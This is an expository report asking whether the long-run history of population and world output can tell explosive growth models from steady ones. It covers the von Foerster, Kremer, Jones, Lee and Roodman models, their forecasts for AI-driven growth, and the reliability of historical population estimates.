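# Can long-run history tell explosive growth models from non-explosive ones?

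## The long-run record, the growth models and the problem of telling them apart

The world's population and output have grown for at least ten thousand years, and the percentage rate of growth has risen over most of that time. Economists call this superexponential growth, while in exponential growth the percentage rate stays constant. Several kinds of mathematical model fit the record tolerably well. When projected forward, some lead to growth without limit, while others settle at a few percent a year or flatten out. Whether the historical record can favour one kind over another depends as much on statistics and the quality of old data as on economics. Forecasters have used the accelerating models to argue that artificial intelligence could speed growth up again.

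### A forecast for November 2026

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an early model of accelerating population growth in *Science*. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Extended forward, the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

The choice of day was a joke, but the curve was serious work. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who pointed out that the day was von Foerster's birthday and that the fitted date had an error of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the article with von Foerster, whose tongue-in-cheek purpose was to urge people to limit population growth before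 finite resources did.

On that day, the world had about 8.3 billion people and was growing by 0.83 percent a year, according to the United Nations projection in *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for July, so even today's total is uncertain by about 100 million. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) reports that the growth rate peaked in 1963 at over 2 percent. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly.

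Cohen objects that von Foerster left no room for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation but a little unfair to the article, which ended with a proposal to hold population constant by cutting the average family to just above two children. The world average in 2026 is 2.23 children per woman.

### The equation and the time it leaves

Write y for the size of the population, or of the economy. The 1960 curve comes from supposing that the growth rate of y is proportional to a power of y itself:

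growth rate = s·y^B

The constant s sets the pace of growth, and the scale exponent, B, sets how strongly size affects the growth rate. If B is zero, the growth rate doesn't depend on size and growth is exponential. Doubling the population doubles the percentage growth rate if B is 1, and raises it by 46 percent if B is 0.55. Growth that follows this equation is hyperbolic if B is above zero and strictly hyperbolic if B is 1. Von Foerster's group found a value of B within about 1 percent of 1.

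With B above zero the solution is

y = [s·B·(T − t)]^(−1/B)

where t is the present date and T is a fixed date in the future. As t approaches T the bracket shrinks to nothing, and because the power is negative, y goes to infinity. A model with this property is an explosive model.

A simple rule gives the time left. If the growth rate is proportional to y^B, then the growth rate itself grows B times as fast as y does. It follows that the reciprocal of the growth rate falls by exactly B every year, and infinity arrives when the reciprocal hits zero:

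time left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

If B = 0.55 and y is initially growing at 3 percent a year, the reciprocal of the growth rate starts at 33.3 and falls by 0.55 a year, reaching zero after about 61 years. The first doubling of y takes 19 years, the second 13 and the third 9. Because each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the one before, infinitely many fit inside the 61 years.

The same rule explains why the 1960 forecast looked good for so long. With B = 1, the curve required population growth of about 1.6 percent in 1963. Actual growth was over 2 percent, so population pulled ahead of the curve. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the forecast date. By then the curve required growth of 3 percent a year, and actual growth had been falling for three decades. The historian Alan MacEachern,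 whom Gibbs also interviewed, says the forecast began to fail around 1993. For the beginning of 2020, the curve predicted about 27 billion people, but the world had fewer than 8 billion.

So the equation's mechanism, a growth rate that rises with population, stopped working about thirty years before its forecast of total population went visibly wrong. A good match to the *level* of population is therefore weak evidence that a growth equation still holds. Applied to the 2026 growth rate, the rule now gives another 120 years. That answer is no more credible than the first, because the growth rate has been falling while population rises, which the equation does not permit.

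### The record in a few figures

Population is one measure of humanity's size, but later work has mostly preferred gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, chose GWP because he considered output a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. His series begins in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so changes in GWP before then mostly reflect changes in population. The early figures are rough estimates, and how scholars arrived at them matters a good deal to the argument.

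Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses that series to show that GWP growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400, and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The economy doubles in about 2,300 years at 0.03 percent growth and in about 23 years at 3 percent. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took some 6,400 years and the second took about 500.

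Those three dates are enough for a crude estimate of B. In a hyperbolic model, a tenfold rise in the growth rate takes nine tenths of the time left before growth becomes infinite. If the first interval's 6,400 years were nine tenths, then 7,100 years remained in 5000 BCE, which makes B about 0.47 and puts infinity around the year 2110. The same calculation for the second interval gives a B of about 0.6 and puts infinity in the late 1950s. The two values of B are fairly close. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) fits a version of the equation with random shocks to the whole series and gets a value between them, 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The two dates for infinity, however, are a century and a half apart, and one has already passed. First crossings of a threshold are noisy data, but even with better methods, the general shape of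 the acceleration is probably much easier to recover than the date of infinity.

Starting from 2019, Roodman's median date for infinity is 2047, which is 28 years away rather than 61. His fitted curve implies that an economy of 2019's size should have been growing at roughly 6.5 percent a year. It was growing at little more than half that rate (GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of under 4 percent a year). The 6.5 percent figure is approximate because his equation also includes depreciation and chance. Roodman likewise reports that growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than one would expect from the earlier record.

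Income per person at the economic frontier, meaning the countries with the highest incomes and best technology, has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. Someone who looks only at this period will forecast more of the same, while someone who looks at ten thousand years of GWP will forecast 30 percent growth within decades. Davidson's first reaction, before considering any theory, is to put some weight on both trends, with more on the recent one for the near future because its data are better. That seems a sensible starting point, though it doesn't explain what produced either trend.

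### What goes into growth

Growth economics treats production as a process that turns inputs into output. The classical inputs were land, labor and capital (tools, machines and buildings). People can't make much more land, so doubling the workers and ploughs on the same fields yields less than double the grain. The fixed-factor share, γ, is the weight of a fixed input like land in production. The larger γ is, the harder growth becomes.

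In the 1950s economists added technology to their growth models, meaning know-how, such as the method for making a steam engine, rather than the engine itself. Economists call ideas nonrival because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Many farmers can rotate crops at the same time, for example, but two cannot use the same plough. A single discovery can therefore raise output everywhere, and a larger population has more discoverers whose findings everyone can share.

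Roodman shows with small numbers how this produces acceleration. His example starts with one unit each of labor, capital, human capital (skills) and technology, and an output of one unit a year. It leaves out land and wear and tear. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to add one unit to every input. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Reinvestment in the next generation is therefore four times as large, so every input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. If technology instead stays at 1 throughout, the other inputs go from 1 to 2 to 4 and so does output, which is ordinary exponential growth.

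This example depends on which inputs are accumulable, meaning that their quantity rises when output rises. Capital is accumulable because people build machines out of what they produce. Technology is too if richer or larger societies invent more. For most of history, so was labor. Better technology fed more people, and population rose until income per person was back at its old level, which economists call the Malthusian feedback, after Thomas Malthus. With all three accumulating, more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas.

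The loop broke in the late nineteenth century with the demographic transition, when birth rates fell as incomes rose and extra output no longer led to extra people. According to Davidson, this is why growth stopped accelerating around then. Capital and technology were still accumulating, but without labor in the loop they were not enough to make growth speed up.

Models differ in how much of this they explain. In an exogenous growth model, technology improves at a rate set from outside the model, say 1 percent a year. Robert Solow's model, the standard one since the 1950s, is of this type, and so are most of the models economists use to project GWP to 2100. In an endogenous growth model, people or resources inside the model produce the technology. A semi-endogenous model adds that ideas get harder to find, so steady growth requires ever more researchers. Two research exponents describe how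 technology is produced. The exponent ψ measures how new technology rises with the number of people, and φ measures how it rises with the technology already known.

Roodman and Davidson disagree about how to explain the steady 2 percent growth. Roodman finds it the harder of the two trends to explain. When every input in a Solow-type model responds to output, constant growth almost never happens, and in his view economists get it only by assuming it. He accepts that population growth is the most plausible outside source of steady growth, but notes that in the United States it fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s while income per person kept growing at the same pace. Davidson thinks the semi-endogenous model can account for the steady growth. The number of researchers has grown exponentially over the last 80 years, much as the model requires, and growth should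 slow once that number can no longer keep growing that fast. This answers Roodman's point about American population, but it implies that the steady 2 percent is a temporary balance between two trends.

### Different models, the same data

The long record can also be read as something other than smooth acceleration. The economist Robin Hanson modelled it as a series of exponential eras, each much faster than the last. Unified growth theory, developed by Oded Galor and David Weil, uses a single set of equations to produce stagnation, take-off and then modern steady growth. Logistic curves accelerate at first and later flatten. World-system macromodels fit a few equations for world population, output and sometimes literacy to global totals.

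Two models are observationally equivalent on a body of data when the data are about as likely under one as under the other. Suppose historians could measure growth at only two moments, and found that it was 1 percent a year when output was 1 unit and 2 percent when output was 4 units. The hyperbolic equation with B = 0.5 and s = 1 percent fits both points, because the square root of 4 is 2. A step-change model, in which growth is 1 percent until a great invention and 2 percent afterward, also fits both. A measurement at 16 units would separate them, because the hyperbolic model predicts 4 percent there and the step-change model still predicts 2. A measurement at 2 units might also help, since the hyperbolic model predicts 1.4 percent there and the step-change model predicts either 1 or 2, but it would settle little if it could be off by half a percentage point.

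Better data can fix that. Identification is a harder problem, because some parameters may be impossible to determine however much data we have. Suppose that s, the 1 percent in the hyperbolic equation, is the share of people who invent things multiplied by what each inventor's work adds to growth. A share of 0.1 and a contribution of 0.1 give 0.01, as do a share of 0.01 and a contribution of 1. A thousand more readings of output and growth would determine s very precisely but couldn't separate its two parts. To do that, somebody has to count inventors. The research exponents raise a similar worry. Both affect the growth of technology, so a long series of population figures may reveal their joint effect more readily than either one.

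Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know whether economic history ruled out very fast growth this century. The choice between models bears on that question because artificial intelligence (AI) might restore the broken loop. If AI systems could do the work of people, in research as well as in production, labor would in effect become accumulable again, because more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Someone who thinks a loop of this kind drove the past acceleration has a reason to expect another. If growth instead rose in a few steps with separate causes, history shows that growth can jump but is much weaker evidence about whether AI would cause a jump.

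Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He defines explosive growth as GWP growth above 30 percent a year, which does not require output to become infinite. In the worked case with B = 0.55, growth rises from 3 to 30 percent a year after 55 years, when the economy is about 66 times its present size, and output becomes infinite only about six years later, in year 61.

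## What each growth model predicts about the speed of growth

So far, this report has treated the scale exponent, B, as a number fitted to a curve. In growth theory, B is a function of the fixed-factor share γ and the research exponents ψ and φ. Writing the rival models in one notation shows that several of them make the same prediction about the Malthusian past but different predictions about the present.

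### Where the scale exponent comes from

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer combined the Malthusian feedback with the idea, from the economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon, that a larger population contains more potential inventors.

Write A for the level of technology and p for population. The amount of land never changes, so it can count as 1 and drop out of the equation. Output is then

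Y = A·p^(1−γ)

and income per person is output divided by p:

Y/p = A·p^(−γ)

With technology unchanged, more people means less income each. The Malthusian assumption is that population rises when income is above some level m and falls when income is below it. (The level m need not be bare physical subsistence.) Kremer begins by supposing that population adjusts instantly, so that income always equals m. Setting A·p^(−γ) equal to m and rearranging gives

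p = (A/m)^(1/γ)

growth rate of p = (1/γ) × growth rate of A

If γ is 1/3, technology that is 1 percent better supports about 3 percent more people at the old income.

The other half of the model describes research. Ȧ ("A-dot") is the amount by which technology rises in a year, and g is a constant for how productive research is:

Ȧ = g·p^ψ·A^φ

Dividing by A turns this into a percentage rate:

growth rate of A = g·p^ψ·A^(φ−1)

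To get an equation in population alone, replace A. Since income is stuck at m, A must equal m·p^γ, and so

growth rate of A = g·m^(φ−1)·p^(ψ − γ(1−φ))

Population grows 1/γ times as fast as technology:

growth rate of p = (g/γ)·m^(φ−1)·p^B, where B = ψ − γ(1−φ)

Everything in front of p^B is constant, so this is the hyperbolic equation from 1960 with an economic explanation. Output is m times population, so the same B applies to GWP.

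The formula for B combines two opposing effects on the growth rate of technology. Doubling the population multiplies research effort by 2^ψ. But in a Malthusian world the population can only have doubled if technology had already risen by a factor of 2^γ, and when φ is below 1, a higher level of technology is harder to raise by a given percentage. This divides the growth rate by 2^(γ(1−φ)), so B is the net exponent, ψ − γ(1−φ).

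When ψ is 1, each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on the size of the population. If φ is also 1, B is 1 whatever the share of land, and growth is strictly hyperbolic. If φ is instead 0, each inventor adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage. With γ = 1/3, B is then 2/3, and doubling the population raises its growth rate by 59 percent instead of 100 percent. A population growing at 0.5 percent a year would reach infinity in 200 years if φ is 1 and in 300 years if φ is 0.

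That is a modest difference for such a large change in how research works. Kremer also shows that the formula still holds when production uses capital, with γ as land's share alone. He considers one third a generous figure for that share. If it is one tenth, moving φ from 1 to 0 lowers B only from 1 to 0.9, so population growth in the Malthusian era provides rather little evidence about φ.

The p in the research equation covers everyone whose discoveries can spread, however slowly, so the model doesn't predict that populous countries grow faster. Kremer's example is that Belgium is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) despite having fewer people, because Belgium can use technology invented elsewhere. He also considers the possibility that poor people invent less, in which case a sudden baby boom that cut incomes could reduce total research. But the long-run result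 doesn't change, because in the Malthusian model population grows in response to better technology and income stays at m.

### A semi-endogenous model can explode

Kremer took the general research equation from Charles Jones, who proposed it to criticize models with φ = 1. In those models, the growth rate of technology rises with population, but this didn't happen in the decades after the Second World War. Jones argued for φ below 1, which makes the model semi-endogenous but doesn't by itself rule out explosive growth.

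He had removed it only for the modern world. Under Malthusian feedback, his model explodes whenever B is above zero, which for φ below 1 is the same as

ψ/(1−φ) > γ

With ψ = 1, φ = 0.5 and γ = 1/3, B is 5/6. Ideas get harder to find in this model, but it still reaches infinity at a finite date because each improvement in technology also increases the number of people looking for the next one. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, derive an inequality of the same form for an economy where AI makes labor accumulable again.

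If B is exactly zero, the Malthusian population grows exponentially. If B is negative, population keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. So in models where people do the research and φ is at most 1, whether growth explodes depends on whether population responds to output and on the sign of B. A reader can't tell whether a model explodes from the label "endogenous" or "semi-endogenous".

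Davidson reaches a similar conclusion by comparing several long-run models. He finds that for φ from 0.5 down to about −2, growth accelerates if labor is accumulable and settles at a steady rate if labor grows independently of output. He takes this as support for his view that the demographic transition, rather than worsening returns to research, ended the acceleration. The inference is sound for most of that range, but near the bottom it depends on land's share. With ψ = 1 and φ = −2, B is 0.7 if land's share is one tenth, but zero if it is Kremer's one third. Under the most pessimistic figures for research and a large role for land, we should therefore not expect a Malthusian explosion.

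The simpler models fit into the same notation. Let a be the rate at which technology improves in an exogenous model. Under Malthusian feedback, population then grows exponentially at a constant rate of a/γ a year. In a step-change model, a jumps to a new value at the start of each era. If technology doesn't improve, population rises toward the most the land can support and levels off, much like the logistic curve biologists use for animals with a limited food supply.

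### When population cannot keep up

Instant adjustment is unrealistic, and Kremer drops it in a fuller version of the model. In that version, population growth is negative at very low incomes, zero at m and positive above m, up to some maximum.

For income per person to stay constant, population has to grow 1/γ times as fast as technology. As technology growth speeds up, income must be a little further above m each generation to produce the faster population growth. Suppose population can't grow faster than 2 percent a year and γ is 1/3. Once technology improves by more than 0.67 percent a year, population can no longer keep up, and income per person rises permanently.

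Kremer then assumes that above a certain income, people have fewer children. He bases this on surveys of the evidence and on several theories of the family, rather than deriving it from the rest of his model. Deriving it is one aim of unified growth theory. With Kremer's assumption, a single set of equations produces accelerating population growth, then rising incomes, then falling population growth.

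If population growth has a maximum rate and φ is no higher than 1, neither population nor technology can reach infinity at a finite date, even if nobody ever chooses a smaller family. The finite date comes from assuming that population adjusts instantly to technology. Kremer regards this as a good approximation while technology changes slowly compared with population, but a poor one later, because technological change keeps accelerating while biology limits how fast people can reproduce.

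The philosopher Toby Ord proves a more general version of this point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He defines a feedback loop's generation time as the time it takes to complete one cycle. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, the loop can complete only finitely many cycles before any date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite in finite time. Ord writes about AI systems that improve their successors, but the argument also applies to a loop that runs through human births.

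An explosive model of the Malthusian past is therefore best read as a claim about how growth changes with size over some range. A good fit over that range would support the claim, even if the model's eventual prediction of infinite size is wrong.

### Growth after the transition

Now suppose that population grows at a steady rate n for reasons unrelated to output. The research equation still holds:

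growth rate of A = g·p^ψ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, this rate can be constant only when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at ψn and the bottom at (1−φ) times the growth rate of A. Setting them equal gives

steady growth rate of A = ψn/(1−φ)

Growth moves toward this rate from above or below. If technology is growing faster than this rate, the denominator of the fraction grows faster than the numerator, and growth slows. With ψ = 1 and population growth of 1 percent a year, the rate is 1 percent a year if φ = 0 and 2 percent if φ = 0.5.

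In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) traces this result to the nonrivalry of ideas. Income per person depends on the total number of ideas, so it keeps growing only while the number of researchers grows.

Jones's model leaves out land. With land included, each extra percent of population lowers income per person by γ percent, so

growth rate of income per person = [ψ/(1−φ) − γ]·n = B·n/(1−φ)

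The exponent B, which determines whether the Malthusian economy explodes, also determines whether a growing modern population gets richer or poorer. If the semi-endogenous model is right about modern growth, and population growth raises incomes in the long run, then the same economy would have had accelerating growth under Malthusian conditions. This relies on the strong assumption that ψ, φ and the share of land have stayed the same over the centuries. Still, someone who accepts semi-endogenous growth today can't easily dismiss accelerating growth in the past.

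Erdil and Besiroglu also derive the prediction that long-run economic growth should be at most of the same order as the fastest population growth, around 3 percent a year. This holds if φ is well below 1. As φ approaches 1, the multiplier 1/(1−φ) becomes very large, and economic growth could be many times population growth.

The steady-state formula is hard to test against modern data because the economy approaches the steady state slowly. Near it, the gap between actual and steady growth shrinks at a rate of about ψn a year. With ψ = 1 and n = 1 percent, half the gap remains after 70 years. Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about 20 percent of U.S. growth since 1950. More schooling, better use of people's talents and a rising share of people doing research account for the rest, and none of these can continue forever. This slow transition is a reasonable defence against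 the objection that growth hasn't followed American population, but it also makes the theory hard to refute with less than a century of data.

The steady state may not be stable in every version, either. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) find in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* that innovation can cycle repeatedly instead of settling down if existing knowledge makes new ideas hard enough to find.

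If φ = 1, technology grows at the rate g·p^ψ, so a constant population produces constant growth. In a semi-endogenous model, where φ is below 1, growth fades toward zero when the population is constant. If φ = 1 and the population grows, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. At ψ = 1 and n = 1 percent, it doubles about every 70 years but never becomes infinite.

If φ is above 1, technology explodes even with a constant population. Kremer uses such a case to show how little can be inferred from B alone. With γ = 1/3, the values ψ = 0 and φ = 4 give B = 1, as do ψ = 1 and φ = 1. The number of people has no effect on invention in the first model but accounts for all of it in the second. Both models predict the same Malthusian population growth, but they predict very different growth today.

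### Acceleration without a finite date

Kremer adapted his model from one that the demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988. Lee followed the economist Ester Boserup, who argued that people adopt new techniques when a growing population strains existing ones. Kremer objected that rising incomes should then have reduced the effort to invent, whereas incomes and the pace of invention rose together over most of history.

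The mathematical difference lies elsewhere. In Davidson's simplified version of Lee's model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the *logarithm* of population, where Kremer has a power. If population adjusts quickly, its own growth rate is then proportional to its logarithm too:

growth rate of p = c·log p

Each doubling of population now adds a fixed amount to the growth rate. With Kremer's B = 1, each doubling doubles it.

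As a simplified example, suppose population growth starts at 0.1 percent a year, stays constant during each doubling and steps up at the end of it. In a Lee-type model, growth rises to 0.2, 0.3 and then 0.4 percent, and the first four doublings take roughly 690, 350, 230 and 170 years. In a Kremer-type model, growth rises to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.8 percent, and the doublings take roughly 690, 350, 170 and 90 years. The Kremer times never add up to more than about 1,390 years, however many doublings there are. The Lee times are 690 years multiplied by 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit.

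Population in Lee's model follows a double exponential, so its logarithm grows exponentially. Its growth accelerates forever, but population is finite at every date. Ord gives a general test for whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time, which is to add up the time each small increase takes as size rises without limit and see whether the total is finite. The total is finite when the rate of increase is proportional to size raised to any power above 1, but infinite when it is proportional to size times its logarithm.

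The models' predictions are nearly the same at first but very different for the distant future. After four doublings, the two examples are only about 150 years apart in a history of about 1,400 years. Someone with rough population estimates could easily fit both models to them, and would have no strong reason from economic theory to prefer a power function to a logarithm.

### Why steady growth is rare when everything responds to output

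Each model so far has one or two quantities that change over time. Roodman studies a broader family of models with any number of inputs, such as machines, people, skills and technology. Each input grows through reinvested output and also wears out. He claims that constant positive growth almost never happens in these models.

To see why with just two inputs, let K stand for machines, people and skills together, with land's share γ as before, so that Y = A·K^(1−γ). The growth rate of K depends on how much output can be reinvested per unit of K. That rate can be constant only if Y and K grow equally fast, which requires A to grow at γ times the rate of K.

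Technology imposes a second condition. In Roodman's version, research uses up output instead of employing people directly, so its growth rate is proportional to Y·A^(φ−1). That is constant only if Y grows at (1−φ) times the rate of A. Putting the two conditions together,

growth rate of K = γ(1−φ) × growth rate of K

Growth can be constant only if it is zero or γ(1−φ) is *exactly* 1. If land's share, γ, is 0.1, the second condition requires a φ of −9. Growth tends to accelerate if φ is above −9 and dies away if φ is below it. This is the Malthusian condition again, since setting B to zero with ψ = 1 gives the same value. Roodman notes that even pessimistic evidence on research suggests a φ of only about −3.

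The same argument applies with more inputs. Each input adds one equation with zero on its right-hand side. If the equations are independent, the only solution is for all the growth rates to be zero. Zero growth is unstable for plausible values. Roodman simulates two economies with four inputs whose starting stocks of machines, skills and technology differ by about a third of one percent. One explodes around 1800, a date he chose for realism, while the other shrinks because wear and tear outpaces reinvestment.

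These simulations suggest that theory is of limited use for predicting timing. They also help justify fitting a single B to a single series, as Roodman does with GWP. As his many-input economy nears an explosion, all the exploding inputs approach infinity at the same date, and each follows the simple hyperbolic equation more and more closely, with one shared exponent.

Steady growth becomes possible when at least one input grows at a rate set outside the model. If labor grows at rate n regardless of output, one of the equations contains n instead of zero, and the rest can balance at growth rates proportional to n. Roodman objects to this assumption in the Solow model, though it arguably describes how population behaves after the demographic transition.

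A labor supply that doesn't depend on output isn't always enough to prevent explosive growth, however. Where output funds research directly, machines and technology can form a feedback loop that doesn't involve population. Davidson calculates that, with a capital share of 0.4, growth is steady only if φ is below about −0.67. Above that value, the economy explodes even after the transition. His estimates of φ using Roodman's method fall on both sides of this threshold, depending on how far back the data go. Breaking the link from output to population therefore stops the explosion for any φ below 1 if research requires people, but φ has to be a good deal lower if money and equipment are enough.

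### The predictions side by side

The table assumes that ψ is above zero except where φ is above 1, and that B is above zero in the semi-endogenous row. Models with the same mark in a column predict the same form of growth, so an observer who saw only that column could tell them apart only by the size of the growth rates, if at all.

| Model | Population growth under Malthusian feedback | Growth of income per person after the transition, population growing at n | The same, with constant population |
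|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous technology, improving at rate a | Constant, a/γ | Constant, a − γn ‡ | Constant, a § |
| Step change | Constant within an era, then jumps | Constant until the next jump ‡ | Constant until the next jump § |
| Technology that never improves | Falls to zero as population levels off | Negative, −γn | Zero |
| Semi-endogenous, φ below 1 | Hyperbolic, B = ψ − γ(1−φ) † | Settles at Bn/(1−φ) ‡ | Fades toward zero |
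| Fully endogenous, φ = 1 | Hyperbolic, B = ψ † | Rises without limit, no finite date | Constant § |
| φ above 1 | Hyperbolic, B above ψ † | Explodes | Explodes |
| Lee's logarithmic model | Rises without limit, no finite date | Rises by a fixed amount each year | Constant § |
| Research paid for out of output, land's share 0.1, φ above −9 | Close to hyperbolic as the explosion nears † | Settles at a constant rate ‡ if φ is below about −0.67, otherwise explodes | Fades toward zero if φ is below about −0.67, otherwise explodes |

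## How the historical series were made and how far they can be trusted

To tell these models apart, an economist needs growth rates from times when the world had 5 million, 50 million and 500 million people. Nobody measured these rates at the time, since modern censuses began in the late eighteenth century and most countries held their first one in the nineteenth. All earlier figures are reconstructions, and many of them come from a single book.

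### Where the population figures come from

Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers, published the *Atlas of World Population History* with Richard Jones in 1978. Kremer took his population figures for 10,000 BCE to 1900 from this atlas. For three earlier dates he used a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey, and for later years he used United Nations yearbooks and an almanac.

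Deevey calculated his population figures by multiplying an assumed inhabited area by an assumed population density. For 300,000 BCE, he used 85 million square kilometres and 0.012 people per square kilometre, which gives about 1 million people. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* (Dow and Reed, 2008) explains that estimates of this kind take their densities from modern hunter-gatherers. The total can then grow just because people settled new continents, which doesn't necessarily require better technology, though boats and warm clothing sometimes helped. This is a problem for a model that uses population growth as a proxy for technological progress.

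According to Kremer, the figures from 10,000 to 500 BCE are based on archaeological and anthropological evidence. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) tried to trace them and concluded that they all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

From 200 BCE onward the atlas adds up estimates for separate regions. Roman and Chinese censuses support some of these, but many others have almost no evidence behind them. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021, published in the *Journal of Economic History* in 2023) collects admissions that McEvedy and Jones made in the atlas. They joked that “we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often.” They wrote that there were almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages. For Burma they had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from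 1871, yet they gave populations back to 400 BCE.

The table compares some of Kremer's rows with HYDE 3.2, a database of past population and land use that climate modellers use. The HYDE totals and ranges come from *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017). Each growth rate is the yearly average from that row's date to the next.

| Year | McEvedy and Jones, millions | HYDE 3.2, millions (range) | Growth, McEvedy and Jones | Growth, HYDE |
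|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 4.4 (under 0.01 to 8.9) | 0.0045% | 0.029% |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 19 (2 to 36) | 0.071% | 0.050% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 232 (58 to 406) | 0.044% | 0.033% |
| 1000 | 265 | 323 (176 to 568) | 0.12% | 0.087% |
| 1700 | 610 | 592 (444 to 740) | 0.39% | 0.47% |
| 1800 | 900 | 943 (802 to 1,086) | 0.59% | 0.56% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 1,643 (1,561 to 1,725) | – | – |

The ranges are plus or minus 25 percent in 1700, 75 percent in 1 CE and about 100 percent in 10,000 BCE. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues based them partly on the spread of published estimates and partly on their own judgement. They say that values outside the ranges are very unlikely, but don't give a numerical probability.

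The two series largely agree from 1700 on, but in 5000 BCE they differ by a factor of nearly four. As a result, growth speeds up sixteenfold after 5000 BCE in the first series and less than twofold in the second. The evidence behind them isn't good enough to show which is right. Both series also show growth slowing down in the first millennium CE, which a smoothly accelerating model can explain only as chance or errors in the data.

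### Ancient output is population under another name

Estimates of output depend mostly on the economic historian Angus Maddison, who estimated gross world product for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and for later dates. He put income per person at $467 in the year 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500.

Extending the estimates further back requires a theory. De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) multiplied Kremer's populations by incomes per person inferred from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. De Long assumed that the same relation held earlier, as the Malthusian feedback would suggest.

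Roodman objects that De Long's relation comes from the period when the world was leaving the Malthusian equilibrium, so it may not hold for earlier times. It also matches Maddison's later estimates poorly. De Long's method shows income rising from $404 to $494 over the first millennium, while Maddison's estimates show a slight fall. De Long also made a version that quadruples growth between 1800 and 2000 to account for better and more varied goods. Roodman doesn't use it, because goods improved before 1800 too and he couldn't say by how much.

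His own, simpler method sets income at $400 in 10,000 BCE and uses Maddison's figure for the year 1. Between those dates, he assumes the logarithm of income rose linearly with the logarithm of population. Population rose by a factor of 42.5 and income by a factor of only 1.17, so output growth in every interval before 1 CE is population growth multiplied by 1.04. For 5000 BCE, the method gives an income of about $404.

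A model that fits both ancient population and ancient output has therefore passed only one test. The method also gets some later episodes wrong. In Roodman's series, income falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400 because population fell, but historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death.

### What an error does to a growth rate

The models make predictions about growth rates, and errors in population affect these in a way that depends on the time between two dates:

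error in growth rate = (log error at the end − log error at the start) / years between

The next table applies this to pairs of neighbouring dates in Kremer's series. It changes only the first population of each pair, by the percentage HYDE gives for that date.

| Interval | Recorded growth per year | If the first population was really at the top of its range | If it was really at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
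| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | 0.0045% | −0.009% | No upper limit |
| 1 to 200 CE | 0.056% | −0.23% | 0.75% |
| 1700 to 1750 | 0.33% | −0.11% | 0.91% |

Even for 1700, the range is wide enough that apparent growth could really have been decline. Growth rates are somewhat more reliable than this implies, because a compiler who used the same method for both dates probably made similar mistakes in each. If both figures are 30 percent too low, the growth rate between them is still correct.

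Errors in the estimates also distort growth rates less when the rates are averaged over long periods. A 75 percent error in the figure for the year 1 changes the average growth rate since 10,000 BCE by at most 0.014 percentage points. Kremer uses this reasoning to defend his oldest figures. His population for 300,000 BCE may be wrong by a large factor, but growth over the next 275,000 years was certainly tiny, so the error in that growth rate is probably smaller than the error in the rate for 1600 to 1650. His argument is correct, and it means that long averages deserve more trust than individual rows of the data. Roodman is more cautious and gives his oldest observations a third of the weight of modern ones.

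Kremer also argues that independent errors in the population estimates should hide acceleration rather than create it. Suppose a compiler records 180 million people when there were really 200 million. If the estimate for 200 years later is correct, growth over that period will look about 0.05 percentage points a year too fast. The error therefore makes a smaller population appear to grow faster, whereas an accelerating model predicts that smaller populations grow more slowly.

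This is true on average over many independent errors, but it helps little when the case for acceleration depends on a few dates. To see whether growth sped up, we compare two neighbouring intervals, which share the population figure for the date between them. If that figure is too low, growth looks too slow in the first interval and too fast in the second.

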